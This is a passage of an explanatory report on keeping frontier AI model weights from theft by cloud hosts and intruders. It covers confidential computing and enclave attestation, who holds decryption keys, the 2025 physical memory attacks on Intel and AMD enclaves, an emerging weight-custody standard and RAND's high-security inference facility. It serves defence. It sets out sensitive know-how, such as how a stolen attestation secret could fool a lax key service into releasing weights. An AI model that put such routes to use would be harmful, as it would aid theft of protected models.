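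A developer can also expose its weights when it leaves a host. Cape Fear Advisors reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then have to make sure that none of the more than 220,000 chips, or the storage attached to them, held a readable copy of its weights before a rival developer took the hardware back.

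## Keeping the host from reading the weights

If a cloud host never held a readable copy of Anthropic's weights, Anthropic would have less to wipe from the host's machines after leaving. Confidential computing aims to make this possible by keeping data encrypted in memory while it is in use. A developer could then use a hyperscaler's buildings, guards and security staff without trusting its administrators with the model. The technique already provides much of this protection, but it is weakest against people who can open the servers.

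### From encrypted file to running model

Encrypting weights in storage is easy, but a chip needs the actual numbers to run the model. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they aren't yet practical at the scale of AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs is an AI security company. Its design with Anthropic decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. It works as follows:

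1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and copies them to the host's storage. The key stays in a separate key service.
2. The host starts a small loading program in an enclave on one of its servers.
3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of that program and of the software that started it, then signs a report containing the fingerprint. This is attestation. The report also carries a temporary public key that the enclave has just created.
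4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If they match, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
5. The loading program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and passes them to the AI chips.

The host carries the messages in steps 3 and 4 but can't read the key to the weights, because only the enclave can decrypt it. If an administrator replaced the loading program with one that copied the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not send the key.

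The AI chips need protection too. Some NVIDIA chips can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them in their own protected memory. A developer using chips without this feature can attach them to an enclave on the main processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted from the enclave to the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure. Their design also doesn't cover the links between AI chips, although a frontier model needs many chips working together.

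NVIDIA's newest hardware narrows that gap. According to NVIDIA, its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack protects 72 AI chips and the links between them as a single area. By chip count alone, Kimi K3, which has a recommended minimum of 64 accelerators, would fit in one rack. NVIDIA also says that protected machines reach up to 98% of normal performance. In that best case, a developer would need about 204 extra chips for every 10,000 it uses now, a modest cost for protecting a model that was expensive to train.

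### Who controls the key

The host's own key service is the most convenient place to keep the key that decrypts the weights, but it is a poor choice for a developer that distrusts the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights itself. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account at the host could also find the encrypted weights, change the rules to grant that account access, and decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave.

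A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, at another host or in its own building. This keeps the key from the host, but the developer must build a secure service, protect its connection to the enclave and check attestation reports correctly. A mistake in checking could let a malicious program pass as the approved one. The strictest option puts the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires this option, but it is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

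The developer also has to trust whoever signs and checks the attestation report. On Amazon's Nitro servers, the report comes from Amazon's own virtualization layer. That can protect a developer from an ordinary Amazon administrator, but much less from an executive who could order changes to the system. Google offers more separation for some workloads. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) explains that customers of Google's Confidential Space service can have Intel check the report before the key service releases a key. A corrupt manager at Google would then have to get past Intel's check as well.

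Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the decryption key and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A developer could compare the records with its list of planned launches, and a key released to a server that nobody meant to start would be a strong sign of theft.

### What the method leaves exposed

| Route to the weights | Does confidential computing close it? |
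|---|---|
| Copying files or backups from the host's storage | Yes, as long as the thief can't get the key |
| Reading a server's memory remotely as an administrator | Yes, unless the enclave or the chip has a flaw |
| Escaping from a neighbouring customer's virtual machine | Mostly, with the same exception |
| Tampering with a server by hand | Not reliably |
| Taking over an account that can change the key service's rules | No |
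| Exploiting a flaw in the loading program | No |
| Copying unencrypted weights from training or research systems | No |

The first three routes matter a lot when choosing a host, because they include many of the faults that researchers found in specialist GPU clouds and at Azure. With confidential computing, a developer could rent from a cloud with mediocre tenant isolation and still keep its weights from other tenants. This narrows the security gap between a hyperscaler and a smaller cloud, at least against remote attackers.

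The remaining routes depend largely on the developer. The loading program has to decrypt the weights, so a flaw in it can expose them no matter how good the hardware is. An attacker who breaks into the system that builds the program can insert code that leaks the weights. The key service would still release the key because the altered program would have an approved fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and host each build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical, so that an attacker would have to compromise both build systems.

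If engineers fix a flaw in the program but forget to withdraw the old version's access, a thief can start the old version and the key service will treat it as genuine. A thief can also copy the encrypted weights and wait until a key is stolen or someone finds a better way to break the encryption. The model will lose commercial value in the meantime, but if it is dangerous today, it may still be dangerous in five years.

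In an invented example, the chance of theft is 3% through the developer and 1% through the host, or 4.0% in total. If confidential computing removes four fifths of the host's share, the total falls to 3.2%. If it also keeps the developer's own staff from reading the weights, and this cuts the developer's share to 2%, the total falls to 2.2%. A developer that already uses a good host may therefore gain more from using confidential computing to restrict its own employees than from using it to restrict the host.

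For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer should have no direct access to the weights. The developer could train the model in an enclave from the beginning, or train it on tightly guarded servers, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy every unencrypted copy. Either approach would make everyday research on the model harder, because researchers could work with it only through approved programs.

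### The physical attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that broke the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors. Each attack required someone to fit a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's protections, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR5 is the newer type of memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | Protections broken |
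|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The first two costs come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM affected confidential computing on public clouds' DDR4 machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its third-generation Xeon processors as the targets of the two earlier attacks, and its fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as the targets of TEE.fail.

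Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and think a hobbyist could do the same. On RAND's scale, this brings equipment that only an OC3 attacker could afford down to about the budget of an OC1 attacker. Getting to the server is still much harder than paying for the equipment.

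All three attacks exploited the fact that these processors encrypt the same data in the same place in memory to the same result every time, which lets an observer learn from repetitions. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix this with an update to the processors' internal code. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for new hardware isn't realistic either, partly because Intel has dropped an older design for personal computers that avoided the problem but ran more slowly.

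TEE.fail could also expose weights far from the server it was used on. Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret an Intel processor uses to sign attestation reports, even though Intel's checks still rated the machine as fully trusted. This let them forge reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They did not need to read the NVIDIA chip's memory, because NVIDIA's system, SecurityWeek explains, relies on the Intel or AMD processor beside it.

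A thief with such a secret could get a key service with lax checks to release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. A thief who also had the encrypted files could then decrypt the weights without reading the memory of dozens of AI chips. The thief might not even have to enter the host's building, because a key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would also accept one that the thief had bought and tampered with at home.

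Developers can close this remote route by having the key service accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Some blockchain projects are adopting such lists, according to Chuang and colleagues, and others check that a machine is at a recognised cloud provider. A thief must then tamper with a machine on the list, which few outsiders can reach but the host's technicians can reach every day.

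### The makers' position and the host's staff

Intel and AMD say they don't promise that their products will stop attacks requiring physical access. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail and that there is no known use of the attack by criminals or spies. The companies' position is reasonable if customers use the technology as an extra defence in a building they already trust. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that the purpose of secure enclaves is to protect data from somebody with physical access.

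Schneier's objection is stronger when a developer wants to protect AI weights from the host itself. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM researchers expected the likely attackers to include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, and people who could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. Technicians routinely replace memory, so a colleague or camera operator might see nothing unusual.

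A technician would still have difficulty acting alone. Schneier notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, and the thief would need the encrypted weights from storage. An administrator could supply both. A host could therefore protect the weights by giving the two jobs to different people, but an executive who ordered the theft could have them work together. With confidential computing, such an executive would have to involve more people and take more risk, but the theft would still be possible.

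RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include an enclave protected against physical attacks. The Intel and AMD processors don't meet that condition by themselves, since their makers disclaim such protection. A developer needs locked cages, tamper sensors and cameras controlled by its own staff, or at least by somebody who doesn't report to the host. The developer could also remove a server from the approved list whenever the host takes it out of service for repair, and inspect it before putting it back on the list.

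### What developers use and what companies sell

The leading developers have published much more about designs for protecting weights than about putting those designs into use. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post accompanying the 2025 paper, describes early research and says it is too soon to predict what features will result. Anthropic was building a small loading program that would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed. Most of Anthropic's serving software, which changes often, would stay outside the protected part of the system and have no access to readable weights.

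That would help against an intruder in Anthropic's own software, but not much against the host. Not all of Anthropic's AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and the company said it would meanwhile rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the virtualization layer. Those are the parts through which a host's staff could reach the weights.

The variety of chips is still a practical problem for developers with several hosts. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support the technique. If Anthropic served the same model from protected NVIDIA machines and unprotected TPUs, a thief at the TPU host could target the unprotected copy. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its main models in enclaves at any hyperscaler.

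Other companies have gone further, though usually to protect customers' data. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs its AI features on servers, to Google's cloud, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Lugani and Narjala say the aim is to protect users' privacy. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells an encrypted service. Cohere's *Security Model* warns that without confidential computing an infrastructure provider can read anything in a server's memory, but the service's stated purpose is to protect prompts and responses.

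The closest public example of a frontier developer protecting its weights from a host is SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. NVIDIA lists it with Dell as using confidential computing on Blackwell chips to protect model weights installed on customers' premises, where the customer is the host. The same technique should work at a large cloud provider, but this example doesn't show that SpaceXAI uses it there.

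Products aimed at frontier developers are very new. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers run protected models on whole machines at hyperscalers, specialist clouds and other companies, according to Sina News (2026). The developer operates the machine and checks the attestation itself, so the provider doesn't need access to the software. This would suit the largest developers, who already rent whole machines from specialist clouds. But the announcement isn't evidence of how many frontier models run on the product.

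General adoption figures for confidential computing don't help much either, because a bank that protects one payment database would count as a user. VentureBeat cites a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 18% of organisations used the technology in production and 57% were running pilots. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Such systems would protect users' requests, and the same enclaves could protect the weights.

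### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers that want to send encrypted weights to many hosts need a common way to state who may decrypt them. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a developer preview of a proposed standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until a server proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

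Before decrypting the weights, a server has to answer a fresh challenge with an attestation report, so a thief can't reuse an old report. A key broker then checks the signatures, whether the hardware's credentials have been revoked, and whether the running program meets the developer's conditions. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

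OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic checks on the AI chip.

The standard also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a secret extracted from a processor, as in TEE.fail. OPAQUE acknowledges these physical attacks. The manifest could make good controls easier to apply across hosts, but a developer would have to test the manifest on the machines it plans to use and restrict it to approved processors.

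### RAND's purpose-built data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed from the start to run finished models at SL5. Its designers would remove everything the model doesn't need instead of adding enclaves to a general cloud.

Partitioning divides the facility into parts, with strict rules about what can pass between them. An intruder who breaks into the part that receives customers' requests should not gain access to the part that holds the weights. A single-purpose facility needs far fewer connections between its parts than a general cloud does.

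One-way data links, or data diodes, let information through in only one direction. For example, a fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other can't carry data back. A link that brings requests into the facility therefore can't carry the weights out, even if an intruder controls all the software. The model's answers have to leave over another link, which could also carry stolen data, though a limit on its outgoing data rate could make theft very slow. A facility producing a thousand tokens a second needs to send out only about 32 kilobits a second, and a terabyte would take almost eight years to send at that rate.

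Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or circuit behaves as its specification requires. The proof can cover every possible case, including those that ordinary testing would miss. RAND proposes formal verification for the critical components and for the rules governing communication between the separate parts. This is practical only if the components are small, so RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built features.

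A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so it doesn't prevent attacks that the specification allows. The Intel and AMD processors attacked in TEE.fail encrypted memory as designed. Proving that the circuits did this correctly would not have stopped the attack unless the specification had also ruled out repeated encrypted results. A proof about software also can't stop a guard from letting a stranger into the building, so RAND's design restricts physical access too.

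RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints on where such a facility would be useful. Most internet services need data to flow in both directions on the same connection, so ordinary software won't work across a one-way link without changes. An agent that browses websites and runs programs for its user would be a poor fit. Fixed software also makes it harder to install a new model or correct a fault, since the operator would have to check that the change hadn't weakened the protection.

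RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for public chatbots. This partly answers Thiergart's question, since RAND thinks it is possible to serve customers at SL5, but only those who can accept severe limits. The facility also protects only the copies of the weights inside it.

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. In August 2026, it said that operators could build these facilities with proven technology. The two judgements don't necessarily conflict, because the new design gives up many of the features that make a general AI service hard to secure. But RAND also urged readers to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that there was no finished facility to test.

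### Who could build one

The hyperscalers Amazon and Microsoft already run isolated regions for US government secrets, so they should know how to buy equipment through controlled suppliers, staff a guarded building and vet the people who enter it. A developer would need years to acquire these skills, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned about high-security facilities in general.

But a hyperscaler that built and ran the facility would again have technicians with physical access to the hardware holding the weights. The developer could reduce this problem by holding the keys, approving every software change and hiring its own guards. An independent inspector could compare the finished building and hardware with the design before any weights arrived. Because the system would be small and its software fixed, the inspector could check it much more thoroughly than an ordinary cloud region,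 which changes every day.

A large developer could also build such a facility itself. One for a small group of users might need only a few racks of chips, which would make it cheaper and easier to staff than a closed campus for training models. Anthropic, for example, could set aside part of a building it leases under Anthropic Direct, though it would have to keep the landlord's technicians out or supervise them closely.

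A government has less reason to steal from a domestic developer for commercial gain, and it can supply cleared staff and protection from foreign spies. But it might want to use the model in ways the developer would refuse. Government ownership also may not be sufficient security, since RAND lists intelligence agencies that have been breached. A specialist GPU cloud would find the project hardest, unless a more experienced company designed the facility and controlled who entered it.

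For a model used mainly by government agencies, a hyperscaler could reasonably build the facility while the developer kept the keys and an outside body inspected the work. A developer more worried about theft by the hyperscaler's executives should own the building and employ its technicians, even if it buys the design and equipment elsewhere. Neither arrangement would suit a public model that has to serve millions of people and use the internet, so its developer would still have to choose among ordinary hosts and add as much confidential computing as their chips allow.
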